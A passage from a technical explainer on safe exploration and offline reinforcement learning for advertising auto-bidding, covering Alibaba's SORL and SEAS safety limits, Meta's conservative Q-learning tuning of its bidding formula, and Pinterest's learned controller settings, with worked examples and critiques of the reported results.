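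The live system handled millions of uploads a day and chose among the four resolutions using 39 features of the video, device and connection. The team ran A/B tests with different rewards and values of α from 0 to 0.06, and used the results to choose the next settings to try. Every policy without the check made uploads less reliable. With the check, many settings improved both quality and reliability, and when α was close to zero, reliability did not fall, no matter how large the reward for 1080p was.

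This is good evidence that the check works on average. But the A/B tests compared overall reliability, so they don't show whether the limit held for each kind of user. Some settings also lowered reliability, which meant more failed uploads for real users while the team looked for a good α.

A limit set relative to the current system can also loosen over time. If a company lets each new policy perform up to 2 percent worse than the last, ten releases could lower a 95 percent success rate to about 78 percent without any of them breaking the limit. Keeping the original system as the baseline would prevent this.

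## Exploring with live advertising budgets at Alibaba

Alibaba's bidding logs contained little about what happens when a campaign bids far above or below the running policy, so a learning agent had to try such bids with real advertisers' money. The company's advertising team accepted this provided that the agent performed no more than 5 percent worse than the baseline policy.

Engineers trained earlier bidding agents in simulators because they considered live trials too dangerous. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading a simulator can be.

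### Ten policies in the simulator and on Taobao

Alibaba's simulator replays a campaign's past auctions and lets a new policy bid against the recorded prices. The policy's score is the value it collects divided by the most it could have collected with advance knowledge of every impression and price. The table compares the scores of ten policies with their results in live A/B tests.

| Rank in the simulator | Simulated score | Live result | Live rank |
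|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | −2.5% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.873 | +3.1% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.866 | −3.2% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.866 | +1.2% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.859 | +4.3% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.856 | +4.3% | 2 |
| 7 | 0.854 | +4.4% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.843 | −1.5% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.843 | +3.6% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.811 | +3.8% | 4 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is about −0.5. With only ten policies, chance alone would produce a correlation this far from zero more than 10% of the time, so the table doesn't prove that the simulator ranks good policies backward. But an engineer who trusted the simulator would have launched its top-ranked policy, which did worse than eight of the other nine. The simulator can still help reject bad policies. According to Mou and colleagues, a score below 0.7 can indicate a poor policy, but a score above 0.8 doesn't ensure a good one.

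One reason for the gap is that Taobao runs its auctions in two stages. About a million advertisers compete for each impression, so the platform makes a rough estimate for all of them and passes only about a hundred to the final auction. The simulator contains only the final auctions that the campaign reached. Suppose the shoe shop reached 60 out of 100 final auctions, and a higher bid would have taken it to 80. The simulator has no record of the additional 20 auctions, so it underestimates how much the higher bid would win and spend. Its prices also stay fixed during training, whereas rivals on Taobao change their bids.

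Mou and colleagues doubted that a better simulator would close much of this gap. In their method, sustainable online reinforcement learning (SORL), one policy explores live on Taobao to collect data, an offline method trains a new policy on that data, and the new policy guides the next round of exploration.

### A floor under the whole day

A safety layer can check each of a robot's actions because a single one, such as driving into a wall, can put it in danger at once. Mou and colleagues argue that checking each bid this way makes little sense. A campaign gets into trouble by spending its budget very quickly at a high cost per purchase, or by spending it too slowly. Either takes many bids, so one unusually high bid does no harm if the rest of the day goes well.

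They therefore define safety by the total value of the impressions that a campaign wins in a day. If $V(\mu_s)$ is the expected total under the baseline policy and $V(\pi_e)$ is the expected total under the exploring policy, the requirement is

$$V(\mu_s) - V(\pi_e) \le \epsilon_s, \qquad \epsilon_s = 0.05\,V(\mu_s).$$

The budget remains a separate, hard limit. The baseline was USCB, a bidding policy trained in the simulator and already running on Taobao.

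### How far a bid may move

At each time step, the agent chooses a bid factor $a$, which multiplies every impression's estimated value. The safety zone runs from $\mu_s(s)-\xi$ to $\mu_s(s)+\xi$, where $\mu_s(s)$ is the baseline's factor. The agent may explore inside this zone for $\Delta T$ consecutive steps, starting at step $t_1$, and follows the baseline for the rest of the day.

To find a safe width ξ, Mou and colleagues split the day's loss into contributions from single bids. Take a day with several exploring bids and replace the last one with the baseline's bid. The baseline handles everything afterward in both cases, so the difference is simply the difference between two of the baseline's Q-values. Replacing the bids one at a time, from last to first, turns the exploring policy into the baseline and gives

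$$V(\pi_e)-V(\mu_s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_1+\Delta T-1}\gamma^t\big(Q^{\mu_s}(s_t,a_t)-Q^{\mu_s}(s_t,\mu_s(s_t))\big)\Big].$$

If the Q-value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the bid factor, a single exploring bid loses at most $L\xi$. There are $\Delta T$ of them, and the discount on each is at most $\gamma^{t_1}$. The total loss therefore stays within $\epsilon_s$ if

$$\xi \le \frac{\epsilon_s}{L\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}.$$

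Suppose the baseline collects 1,000 in value a day, so the permitted loss is 50. If changing the factor by 0.1 for one step changes the day's value by at most 10, then $L$ is 100. If the agent explores for ten steps and there is no discounting, ξ is 50 divided by 1,000, or 0.05. When the baseline's factor is 1.00, the agent can try anything from 0.95 to 1.05. If it explores at all 96 steps of a day, the range shrinks to about 0.995 to 1.005.

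The formula also allows a wider zone later in the day, but only because discounting gives later losses less weight. With γ = 0.99, exploration that starts halfway through a 96-step day gets a zone 62 percent wider than exploration that starts in the morning. Money wasted in the evening hurts an advertiser just as much, so this extra width isn't really safe. The live system used γ = 0.999, which reduces the effect to about 5 percent.

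The rate $L$ is harder to pin down. Mou and colleagues derive

$$L = (k_1+k_2)\big[v_M+\gamma(k_3+k_4)\,p_M\big].$$

The sum $k_1+k_2$ limits how many impressions the campaign gains or loses across the two auction stages when its factor changes by one unit. Each impression is worth at most $v_M$ and costs at most $p_M$, and $k_3+k_4$ limits how much future value depends on each unit of money spent. The limit on impressions requires wins to change smoothly with the bid. If 40 impressions become winnable at a factor of exactly 1.00, lowering the factor to 0.99 loses all of them, a change too large for any moderate value of $k_1+k_2$.

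The bound is also pessimistic in ordinary conditions, since it assumes every exploring bid loses value at the fastest possible rate. The Q-values that Mou and colleagues plotted were nearly quadratic, so they are almost flat around the best bid. If the baseline is close to that bid, small deviations lose very little value. The live tests used a width of 0.1, which the paper lists as a setting but does not calculate from the formula.

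### Choosing bids inside the zone

The simplest way to explore is to add random noise to the baseline's factor. SORL instead favors bids that look promising to the policy in training. It gives each factor a weight of

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(a-\mu_s(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\hat Q(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimate of the policy in training. The first term favors factors near the baseline's and the second favors high estimated value. A larger σ spreads the bids out, and a smaller κ gives the estimates more influence. The live system drew 50 candidates evenly from the zone and picked one with probability proportional to its weight.

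With the live settings of σ = 0.15 and κ = 0.3, suppose there are only three candidates:

| Bid factor | Estimated value compared with the baseline's bid | Chance with noise alone | Chance with SORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 31% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 38% | 32% |
| 1.1 | +0.2 | 31% | 50% |

If the estimates are wrong, the agent may favor bad bids, but the zone still limits how bad they can be. In a simulated market, the researchers tried estimates from seven policies of different quality. The worst reduced the day's value by 3.52 percent.

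Training uses a variant of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of bids missing from the data. Training runs that differed only in their random seed could produce policies of very different quality, and without a reliable simulator, the only way to find a good one would be to test them all on advertisers. Mou and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the new Q-values similar in shape to the previous ones. In a live test of ten policies, each trained with a different seed, nine beat USCB by 0.3 to 3.0 percent and one did 0.5 percent worse.

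### What exploration cost and what it gained

The main live test of safety covered 1,300 advertisers. Compared with the baseline, the total value of the impressions they won fell by 1.83 percent with SORL's exploration and 3.32 percent with plain noise. (The paper labels this measure "BuyCnt", but it is not a count of purchases.) Spending rose by 0.67 percent with SORL and 1.11 percent with noise, so value per unit of spending fell by about 2.5 percent and 4.4 percent.

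To test the full method, the researchers collected data from 10,000 advertisers and compared the trained policies with USCB on 1,500 advertisers. The policies collected 3.20, 3.41, 3.57 and 3.75 percent more value than USCB in four successive rounds. Most of this gain didn't come from exploration, because the first-round policy was already 3.20 percent ahead after learning only from data that the baseline collected.

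The value of the exploration itself is uncertain. The lead grew from 3.20 percent to 3.75 percent, an improvement of about 0.5 percent. But when Mou and colleagues tested each policy directly against the previous one, they found gains of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.95 percent, which compound to 2.1 percent. The two figures would agree if the market were stable and the measurements precise.

Either gain could justify the loss from exploring. If each of the three exploring rounds took one day and reduced that day's value by 1.83 percent, the advertisers would lose about 5.5 percent of one day's value. A lasting gain of 0.5 percent would make up for that in about 11 days, and a gain of 2.1 percent in under three.

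### Noise that lasts all day

*Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, argues that nobody can work out the right width for the safety zone in practice, and that a fixed width blocks good bids as readily as bad ones. For example, if the baseline bids far too low, the agent can never try the higher bids that would reveal this.

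Li and colleagues also found that independent noise at each step explores poorly. If the baseline bids too low and noise raises one bid, the campaign spends more than planned, so the baseline lowers the next bid to get back on schedule. A full day of high bids is very unlikely.

The agent therefore adds noise to the policy's parameters once, at the start of the day. One campaign may bid high all day while another bids low, and across thousands of campaigns the platform tries many complete strategies. In a simulated market, this produced days with a total value above 750, while step-by-step noise with the same average result produced almost none. A model of expected rewards then removes some of the effect of luck, and training gives more weight to the best days.

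Exploration of this kind also produces many bad days, and a narrow zone would block the bad and the good together.

### Room to explore from rewards already earned

Li and colleagues' safety module is called Safe Exploration by Adaptive Action Selection (SEAS). At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action $a_e$. SEAS adds the reward the campaign has already earned today to what it can expect if it takes $a_e$ now and follows a safe policy afterward. It permits the action if

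$$\sum_{u<t} r_u + \max_i Q^{\pi_s^i}(s_t,a_e) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,J_s,$$

where $J_s$ is the safe policies' guaranteed performance and ε is the permitted relative loss. Otherwise it takes a safe policy's action.

Suppose a safe policy earns 100 a day on average and ε is 5 percent, so the floor is 95. By the afternoon, the campaign has earned 60. An unusual bid followed by safe bidding would bring another 38, for a total of 98, so SEAS permits it. SEAS would reject a bid with an expected total of 93. If the campaign had already earned 70, SEAS would permit both bids, however far they were from the baseline's bid.

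This resembles older methods of conservative exploration. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes algorithms that use past rewards as an allowance for trying new actions, and points out that no algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards never fall below the baseline's. Many such methods build up the allowance over many episodes, so with a tolerance of 5 percent, 19 normal days would allow a twentieth on which the campaign earned nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires the expected reward in every episode to stay near the baseline's. SEAS also starts again each day, so good results on one day can't offset disastrous results on the next.

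### How luck breaks the guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that the expected daily return is at least $(1-\epsilon)J_s$, whatever the exploring policy does. The result holds if at least one policy earns $J_s$ and the Q-values for the safe policies aren't overestimated. Underestimates only make SEAS more conservative. The theorem doesn't require value to change smoothly with the bid.

After the last exploring action of each day, the agent follows a safe policy, so the proof assumes that the remaining reward equals that policy's Q-value on average. But which action is last depends on luck, because the agent has room to explore again after a good result and has to stop after a bad one.

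Suppose the floor is 95 and the agent tries a bid that leads, with equal chances, to a state where safe bidding would bring 150 or one where it would bring 40. The average is 95, so SEAS permits the bid. If the result is 40, the agent plays safe and ends with 40. If it is 150, the agent can try another bid that lowers its expected total to 95. Its average is then (40 + 95) / 2, or 67.5, far below the floor. The theorem is therefore false as stated when results are random, because the agent can give up the gain from a good result that was needed to offset the loss from a bad one.

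The module could avoid this problem by adding up the expected loss of each exploring bid, compared with safe bidding from the same state, and stopping exploration when the total reached 5. In the example, safe bidding brings 100 at the start, so the opening bid uses up the whole allowance. The agent could not explore again even after a lucky result, and its average would stay at 95. This follows from the same sum that Mou and colleagues used to find the width of their zone. But the module would need accurate estimates of each loss.

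When SEAS uses several safe policies, it takes the highest of their Q-values. This leaves more room to explore but favors overestimates, just as Meituan's agent favored underestimated costs.

### Tests of the adaptive rule

The counterexample needs an exploring policy that wastes its good luck, and random noise rarely does this so thoroughly. In the simulated market, SEAS met every limit that Li and colleagues tried:

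| Permitted loss | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 20.2% | 13.7% | 3.9% | −0.2% | −0.4% | −0.5% |

At limits of 10 percent and below, the exploring policy did slightly better than the safe one, probably because a strict limit lets through mainly the unusual bids with high Q-values. Without SEAS, the full method's exploration broke the 5 percent limit in the early rounds.

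They also compared how much a policy improved after training on data from different kinds of exploration. The improvement was 15.2 percent with no limit, 10.9 percent with SEAS, 3.3 percent with a fixed zone and 2.3 percent with weak noise. The fixed zone had a width of 0.1. A wider zone might have done better, since Mou and colleagues used 0.5 in their own simulated tests and still kept losses under 5 percent. However, the two teams set up their bids somewhat differently.

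Li and colleagues explored with 20,000 campaigns on Alibaba's display advertising platform for one day in each round. They then ran a ten-day A/B test on 1,500 campaigns, comparing the new policy with a fixed policy trained on older logs. The new policies won 1.82, 2.21, 2.94 and 3.59 percent more value in the four rounds. These good results measure the trained policies, but the paper doesn't report how much the 20,000 campaigns lost during exploration, so the evidence that SEAS keeps exploration safe comes only from simulation.

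### An average over advertisers

Mou and colleagues define the 5 percent limit for a single advertiser, but their live test measured the total for 1,300 advertisers. If all the advertisers are the same size, an overall loss of 1.83 percent could mean that one in ten lost 18.3 percent and the others lost nothing. When sizes differ, large advertisers make up most of the total, so heavy losses among small ones may barely change it.

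Using the same zone width for every campaign makes uneven losses likely, because the formula requires a narrower zone for campaigns whose results are more sensitive to the bid. If moving the factor by 0.1 all day reduces one shop's value by 1 percent and another's by 12 percent, a width of 0.1 suits only the first shop.

SEAS can adapt to each campaign if $J_s$ does too. With a single floor of 95 for all campaigns, one that normally earns 1,000 could explore until its expected total fell to 95, a loss of about 90 percent, while one that normally earns 50 could hardly explore at all. The platform therefore needs to estimate normal performance separately for each campaign, perhaps from its budget and product category.

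It is hard to check afterward whether each advertiser was safe. If a shop averages 20 sales a day and they arrive independently, daily sales typically vary by about 4.5, or 22 percent, so a 5 percent loss would be undetectable in a single day. Even after 80 days, the uncertainty in the average would be about 2.5 percent, and the loss would be barely detectable. Alibaba could at least compare groups of similar advertisers, such as those with small budgets, and report results for the worst groups as well as the total.

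Only the advertisers that explore take the loss, but every advertiser on the platform can use the better policy. The platform could spread the cost by rotating which advertisers explore. It could also refund them, as Google does when a campaign exceeds its daily spending limit.

### Tested bidders, simulators and logs since 2025

Kuaishou limits live learning differently. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns which of five to ten existing bidders to use and switches among them as often as every two minutes. The bidders include a PID controller and several offline reinforcement learning policies. A large language model sets the permitted range of bids every hour, and each new bid must also stay within about 20 percent of the last one.

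The agent can't invent an extreme bidding strategy, but it can still choose badly among the bidders it has. In AuctionNet, a simulated ad market, a version that picked bidders at random scored 280, 8 percent below the best single bidder's 306. A drop that large would break Alibaba's limit. The limits on bids also can't guarantee compliance with the budget and cost target, although Wu and colleagues state that they do. Six raises of 20 percent nearly triple a bid, and the cost target depends on the average over many purchases.

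The system launched in December 2025, handling 5 percent of ads for a week, then 20 percent for a week, and then all of them. In the second week, campaigns that met their cost target accounted for 93.2 percent of spending, compared with 90.0 percent under the old system, and the value of conversions was 8.1 percent higher. The agent did worse than the old system on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, so a more conservative bidder handles those.

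Other recent work has gone back to simulators. *AIGB-R1* (2026) trains a bidder against simulated rivals in a market based on AuctionNet, and checks the simulator by replaying recorded campaigns and comparing the results. This check is useful, but it only covers bids that someone has already made, and exploration requires trying new ones.

In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with a new advertiser whose logs come from a cautious bidder. They found that a model trained repeatedly on its own output soon stops improving, because it gets little guidance outside the range of its data. Their method therefore rewards unfamiliar bidding patterns as well as profitable ones. A second model reconstructs each pattern, and a large error indicates that the pattern is unfamiliar. Within three rounds on AuctionNet, the method outperformed a model trained on the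 full dataset. Because the method pushes the bidder away from known behavior, it would need something like SEAS to limit losses on a live platform.

Many systems still learn only from logs. According to Rawat, Meta keeps under-trained bidding policies off live traffic because slightly poor bids can cost millions of dollars within hours. Alibaba's AIGB-Pearl, which is unrelated to Meta's Pearl library, also trains offline. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) give safety and the high cost of live testing as reasons, even though their lead author also led the work on SORL.

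AIGB-Pearl plans how a campaign should spend its budget over the day, and a separate model turns the plan into bids. An evaluator learns from past campaigns to predict how well a plan will do, and the planner is trained to get high scores from it. Without constraints, the planner would drift toward unusual plans that the evaluator scores too highly. To prevent this, the planner must be able to reproduce the plans in the log, and its plans may change only gradually as the requested result rises. If the best day in the log brought 4.0 in sales per unit of budget and the planner aims for 4.2, a limit of 0.5 on this rate of change allows the new plan to differ from the best logged ones by about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This distance is the sum of the differences in the share of the budget spent at each step of the day.

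These constraints also improved results. In eight-day live tests on Taobao, the requirement to reproduce the log raised sales by 1.1 percent, and the limit on gradual change raised them by 1.8 percent. In a 19-day test, AIGB-Pearl produced 3.4 percent more sales than USCB. SORL's final lead over USCB was 3.75 percent, but in a different year and on a different measure, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a company can get gains of about this size without risking advertisers' money on exploration.

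The weak point is still predicting how an untried plan will perform. AIGB-Pearl's evaluator picks the better of two recorded days it hasn't seen in training about 75 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but those days came from bidders that were already running, and a new plan may be harder to judge.

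## Tuning Meta's bidding formula from logged data

A new bidding policy is easier to judge if it stays close to the one already running. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta kept its existing bidding formula and learned better values for its parameters from logged data. Meta trained neural networks to find these values and then discarded the networks, so the live bidder still uses the old formula with new parameter values.

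Meta wanted to keep its formula because bidding mistakes are expensive and advertisers strongly prefer a bidder whose behavior can be explained. The formula needs a single calculation that Meta's servers already perform, whereas the live exploration that Mou, Huo and colleagues ran at Alibaba requires a neural network in the live system to score many candidate bids at every step.

### A formula with adjustable parameters

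The formula sets one bid per campaign every minute. A campaign may enter hundreds or thousands of auctions in that minute, and in each one the system multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a conversion. The reward is the total value of the auctions the campaign wins.

Meta's formula is a piecewise polynomial, which means that different simple equations apply in different ranges of its inputs. It has a couple of dozen parameters. Korenkevych and colleagues explain the method with a simpler controller:

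$$\text{new bid} = \text{last bid} + K_p\,e + K_i\,E .$$

Here $e$ is the present error, such as how far spending has fallen behind schedule, and $E$ is the sum of the errors so far. The parameters $K_p$ and $K_i$ set how strongly the bid responds to each.

Suppose a campaign has spent only 45 percent of its budget after half of its opportunities have passed, so the error is 0.05. Suppose also that the errors so far add up to 0.3 and the last bid was 2.00. If $K_p$ is 1 and $K_i$ is 0.1, the new bid is 2.00 + (1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 2.08. Training can change $K_p$ and $K_i$, but not the form of the equation.

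### Adding noise to live bids

The formula always gives the same bid in the same situation, so its ordinary logs contain little evidence about what a different bid would have done. The team therefore added random noise to live bids on a small share of traffic. If $F_w(s)$ is the formula's bid in state $s$ with parameters $w$, the live bid was

$$F_w(s)\,\big(1+\mathrm{clip}(\varepsilon,\,-0.5,\,0.5)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\,0.05^2).$$

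When the formula's bid is 2.00, the live bid is almost always between 1.80 and 2.20, and clipping keeps it between 1.00 and 3.00. The noise is a percentage of the bid because bids differ by several orders of magnitude. Fixed noise of about 10 cents would hardly change a 50-dollar bid but would be twice the size of a 5-cent one.

The clipping probably never took effect. Its limits are ten standard deviations from the formula's bid, and the largest deviation among even a billion random draws would be only about 30 percent. The small standard deviation kept exploration mild, and the clipping was a backup safeguard.

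This noise lowered performance by about 0.5 percent compared with the formula alone. Korenkevych and colleagues describe this as close to the largest loss that Meta would accept for two weeks of data collection, even on a fraction of traffic.

The log covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions, an average of 6,000 decisions per campaign. A full week has 10,080 minutes, so the average campaign ended after about four days, because it had used up its budget or the advertiser had stopped it.

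When the noise changes every minute, high and low deviations cancel out over a day of 1,440 bids, and the average bid typically differs from the formula's by only 0.13 percent. The log therefore contains millions of single bids that were 5 percent above the formula's, but essentially no campaign that bid 5 percent high all day. The learner has to infer the effect of a lasting change from many brief ones. Li and colleagues found this weakness at Alibaba.

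### Conservative Q-learning

As in RCPO, a critic estimates future reward and an actor adjusts the policy to increase it. The critic is a neural network that can use more information than the formula does, because it is never deployed.

Without live trials, nothing corrects a critic that overestimates bids missing from the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by adding a penalty to the critic's training. The critic minimizes

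$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the penalty, with weight α. Its logarithm depends mostly on the bids with the highest Q-values in each state, so minimizing it mostly lowers those Q-values. The subtracted term raises the Q-values of the bids that the logging policy β made. The last part is ordinary Q-learning, which fits the Q-values to a target $y$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

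Suppose the log contains bids of 1.90 and 2.10 equally often and none of 3.00, but the critic gives 3.00 the highest value. The penalty changes each bid's estimated value in proportion to the difference between its share of the exponential sum and its share of the log.

| Bid | Critic's estimate | Share of the exponential sum | Share of the log | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1 | 11% | 50% | Raises the estimate |
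| 2.10 | 1 | 11% | 50% | Raises the estimate |
| 3.00 | 3 | 79% | 0% | Lowers the estimate |

The estimate for 3.00 falls because no data support it. The estimates for the other two can't rise far, since the squared error pulls them back toward the logged results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes these logged actions as "anchored". As the estimate for 3.00 drops, its share of the sum shrinks, and the penalty gradually stops changing the estimates.

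The penalty on a bid of 3.00 would be the same even if the bid were excellent, because it discourages unfamiliar bids whether or not they are harmful.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the critic's average estimate for a policy at or below the policy's true value. More data reduces the α required. The basic proof assumes that the log contains every possible action in every logged state, which is impossible when bids vary continuously.

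Meta chose α by experiment. In simulation, its critic overestimated some returns, especially for campaigns with small budgets. An error that is the same for every bid is harmless, but if the error grows with the bid, training will push the formula toward overbidding. The published comparison covers each campaign's total return, so it doesn't show whether the error grew with the bid.

Korenkevych and colleagues also adapted the method to bidding:

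- They calculated the penalty only over bids within 50 percent of the old formula's bid. A campaign that normally bids 2 dollars will never bid 2,000, so lowering the value of such a bid wastes effort. About 95 percent of the logged bids fall in the middle fifth of this range, so the penalty still covers many unfamiliar bids.
- They knew the exact distribution of the noise, so they drew 50 fresh bids from it to estimate the subtracted term, instead of relying on the single bid in the log.
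- They trained the critic alone for 300,000 steps before changing the formula, so that the first changes would not follow a critic that had learned nothing.
- They removed a bonus for random behavior that the underlying learner, SAC, uses to encourage exploration, since an offline learner doesn't explore.

The discount factor was 0.9998 per minute, so a purchase one day later counts for 75 percent of its value, and one a week later for 13 percent. Training therefore favors purchases early in a campaign, although most advertisers would presumably value later sales just as much.

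### From the critic to new parameters

During training, the actor drew each bid from a bell curve. The formula set the curve's center, and a second neural network set its width. The formula's parameters started at their live values, so the actor at first bid much like the policy that had produced the log.

For each logged state, the learner calculates how the critic's estimate changes with the bid and how the bid changes with each parameter. Multiplying the two gives the direction in which to move the parameters. In the earlier example, raising $K_p$ by 0.1 raises the bid by 0.005, while raising $K_i$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.03. If the critic's estimate rises with the bid, a plain gradient step increases both parameters, $K_i$ by six times as much as $K_p$.

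The same parameters set the bids in every state, so a change that helps a campaign behind schedule may hurt one that is ahead. The learner averages over batches of 20,000 decisions to find changes that help overall. After training, the team kept the new parameters and discarded both networks.

### Choosing the penalty weight in a simulator

A team that trains a policy offline can't tell from the log which saved version is best, and Meta's A/B test slots were scarce because many teams shared them. Korenkevych and colleagues therefore used a simulator to look for a setting at which any version saved late in training would be good enough.

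The simulator had 100 types of one-day campaign, with different budgets, audiences and traffic patterns. The team generated about 400,000 campaigns with noisy bids, trained agents on them with four different penalty weights, which Rawat lists, and tested each saved version on 1,000 new campaigns.

| Penalty weight α | Result compared with the existing formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unstable, with abrupt changes in performance |
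| 0.01 | Unstable, with abrupt changes in performance |
| 0.1 | Stable, and more than 0.5% better after 400,000 steps |
| 1 | Very little change |

The formula moved toward bids that the critic overestimated when the penalty was too small, and hardly moved when the penalty was too large. The team used a penalty of 0.1 for the production data.

The top policy in Alibaba's simulator did worse than the baseline in live traffic, which is a reason to distrust simulators. Meta relied less on its simulator, using it to choose the training settings. It learned the parameters from real auctions and then tested them live.

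Still, a penalty weight that works well in the simulator may not suit production, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. If a week-long campaign earns seven times as much as a simulated day, squared errors grow about 49-fold but the penalty grows only about sevenfold. Unless engineers rescale the rewards, the same α is about a seventh as strong relative to the squared errors.

### Two live tests

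Meta compared the new parameters with the old ones in two A/B tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion impressions. In the first, before launch, the new parameters improved performance by 0.17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.30 percent. The second was a back-test, with the new parameters already the standard and the old ones as the challenger. The new parameters performed 0.16 percent better, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.27 percent.

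The two results together are fairly convincing, though each alone would be modest evidence because its interval comes close to zero. If the tests were independent, the combined estimate is about 0.17 percent, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.25 percent.

It is less clear how much advertisers gained. The performance measure is a proxy for the total value of the impressions they won, but Meta's revenue also rose significantly, so advertisers paid more. Korenkevych and colleagues don't report how much revenue rose. Advertisers got slightly more for each dollar if it rose by 0.1 percent, but slightly less if it rose by 0.3 percent.

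The gain is also smaller than the 0.5 percent lost while collecting the data, but that loss was temporary and affected only a small share of traffic. If that share were 5 percent, the platform would lose 14 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.35 percent of one day's value, over two weeks of noise. A gain of 0.17 percent a day on all traffic would recover this in about two days, and a gain of 0.05 percent would recover it in a week.

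The comparison is less favorable for the advertisers who supplied the data. An advertiser who lost 0.5 percent of a week's campaign would need about three more campaigns of the same size to recover the loss, and some advertisers won't run another campaign.

Alibaba reported gains of 3 to 4 percent for its learned bidders, about twenty times Meta's gain, though it used different measures and baselines. Rawat attributes Meta's small gain to how good its formula already was. The method's restrictions may also have limited the gain. Training a neural network bidder on the same log would help separate these explanations, but Korenkevych and colleagues had too few test slots for many such comparisons.

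### What the formula makes safer

Keeping the formula makes some checks much easier. Before launch, an engineer can compare the old and new bids across the full range of inputs, including situations missing from the log, and reject the new parameters if any bid moves by more than, say, 10 percent. This is practical for a piecewise polynomial with known input ranges, but proving the same limit for a large neural network is far harder. If something goes wrong after launch, engineers can restore the old parameters, which are only a couple of dozen numbers.

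However, a readable formula can still produce bad bids. In the simple controller, a very large $K_p$ would make bids swing up and down as the campaign alternates between spending too fast and too slowly. Korenkevych and colleagues write that their approach adds no safety costs. This is reasonable for the software that runs the formula, but not for data collection, which deliberately made live bids worse. New parameters also still need testing.

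The method also has no explicit limit on risk beyond the campaign's budget. The agent maximizes expected value, with no ceiling on cost per purchase, no CVaR term and no floor on each advertiser's results. If a type of bid usually does well but ruins one campaign in a hundred, the conservative penalty won't discourage it when the log contains plenty of such bids. Meta could add such a risk limit to the training objective, but the live tests used a bidder without one.

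As at Alibaba, a small average gain could hide losses among small advertisers, because the same parameters apply to every campaign. This is worth checking because the critic makes errors on small budgets, and the published results are only averages.

Finally, the new policy can't do anything that the formula can't express. If Friday evening bids are especially valuable but the formula has no input for the day or hour, the critic may learn this and the actor still can't use it. Offline learning adds another restriction, because the critic's estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from the logged bids. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge both limits. (Pinterest also learns settings for an existing controller, as the next section describes.)

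More flexible bidders trained on logs avoid the first restriction but not the second. *DRIVE*, a 2026 conference paper, still calls live exploration in bidding prohibitively risky and argues that many offline methods average several good strategies into a poor one. For example, if a campaign could do well by spending mostly in the morning or mostly in the evening, a bidder that averages the two may bid too little at both times. Mou and colleagues report that bidders generating a plan for the whole campaign outperform typical offline reinforcement learning, but that earlier versions could not improve beyond a fixed log.

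### Other options in Pearl

Zhu and colleagues write that Pearl's ad-bidding application follows this work, collecting data with some noise and then training offline. Pearl supports several offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning and TD3BC.

TD3BC leaves the critic's training unchanged and restrains the policy instead. It rewards the policy for a high Q-value and penalizes it by the squared distance between its bid and the logged one. If the logged bid was 2.00, a bid of 2.20 has a penalty of 0.04 and a bid of 3.00 has a penalty of 1. Both algorithms keep the policy near the data, but with TD3BC the critic may still greatly overestimate an unfamiliar bid, and the policy will move toward that bid if the estimate is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

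The two A/B tests used conservative Q-learning with Meta's formula, so they aren't evidence for a bidder trained with TD3BC. Zhu and colleagues are also testing Pearl's history module for bidding, because a bidder sees only the winning bid in each auction. If the module summarizes that history with a neural network, Meta would have to run the network in production to use it, which the 2023 design avoided.

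## Pinterest's learned settings for a bid controller

Meta's tuned formula uses one set of parameters for every campaign. Pinterest, a platform where people search for and save images, chooses settings for each campaign separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RLBP. An ordinary PID controller still sets the bids and adjusts them within seconds. Once a day, an agent picks one of nine settings for each campaign's controller. All nine are small changes from the default.

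The small menu of settings is the safety module. It works like an action filter that engineers apply once, before training, by leaving out any settings they consider risky. Zhou and colleagues decided against an agent that bids directly because a neural network can badly overspend or underspend, and engineers may not be able to find the cause quickly.

### How a PID controller sets a bid

*Bid Optimization by Multivariable Control in Display Advertising* (2019), which describes work at Alibaba, calls PID the most widely adopted feedback controller in the industry. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, explains how a typical one works. The platform forecasts how many auctions a campaign could enter in each 15-minute period and divides the daily budget in proportion. If a period is expected to contain 2 percent of the day's auctions, a campaign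 with a daily budget of $100 should spend $2 during that period.

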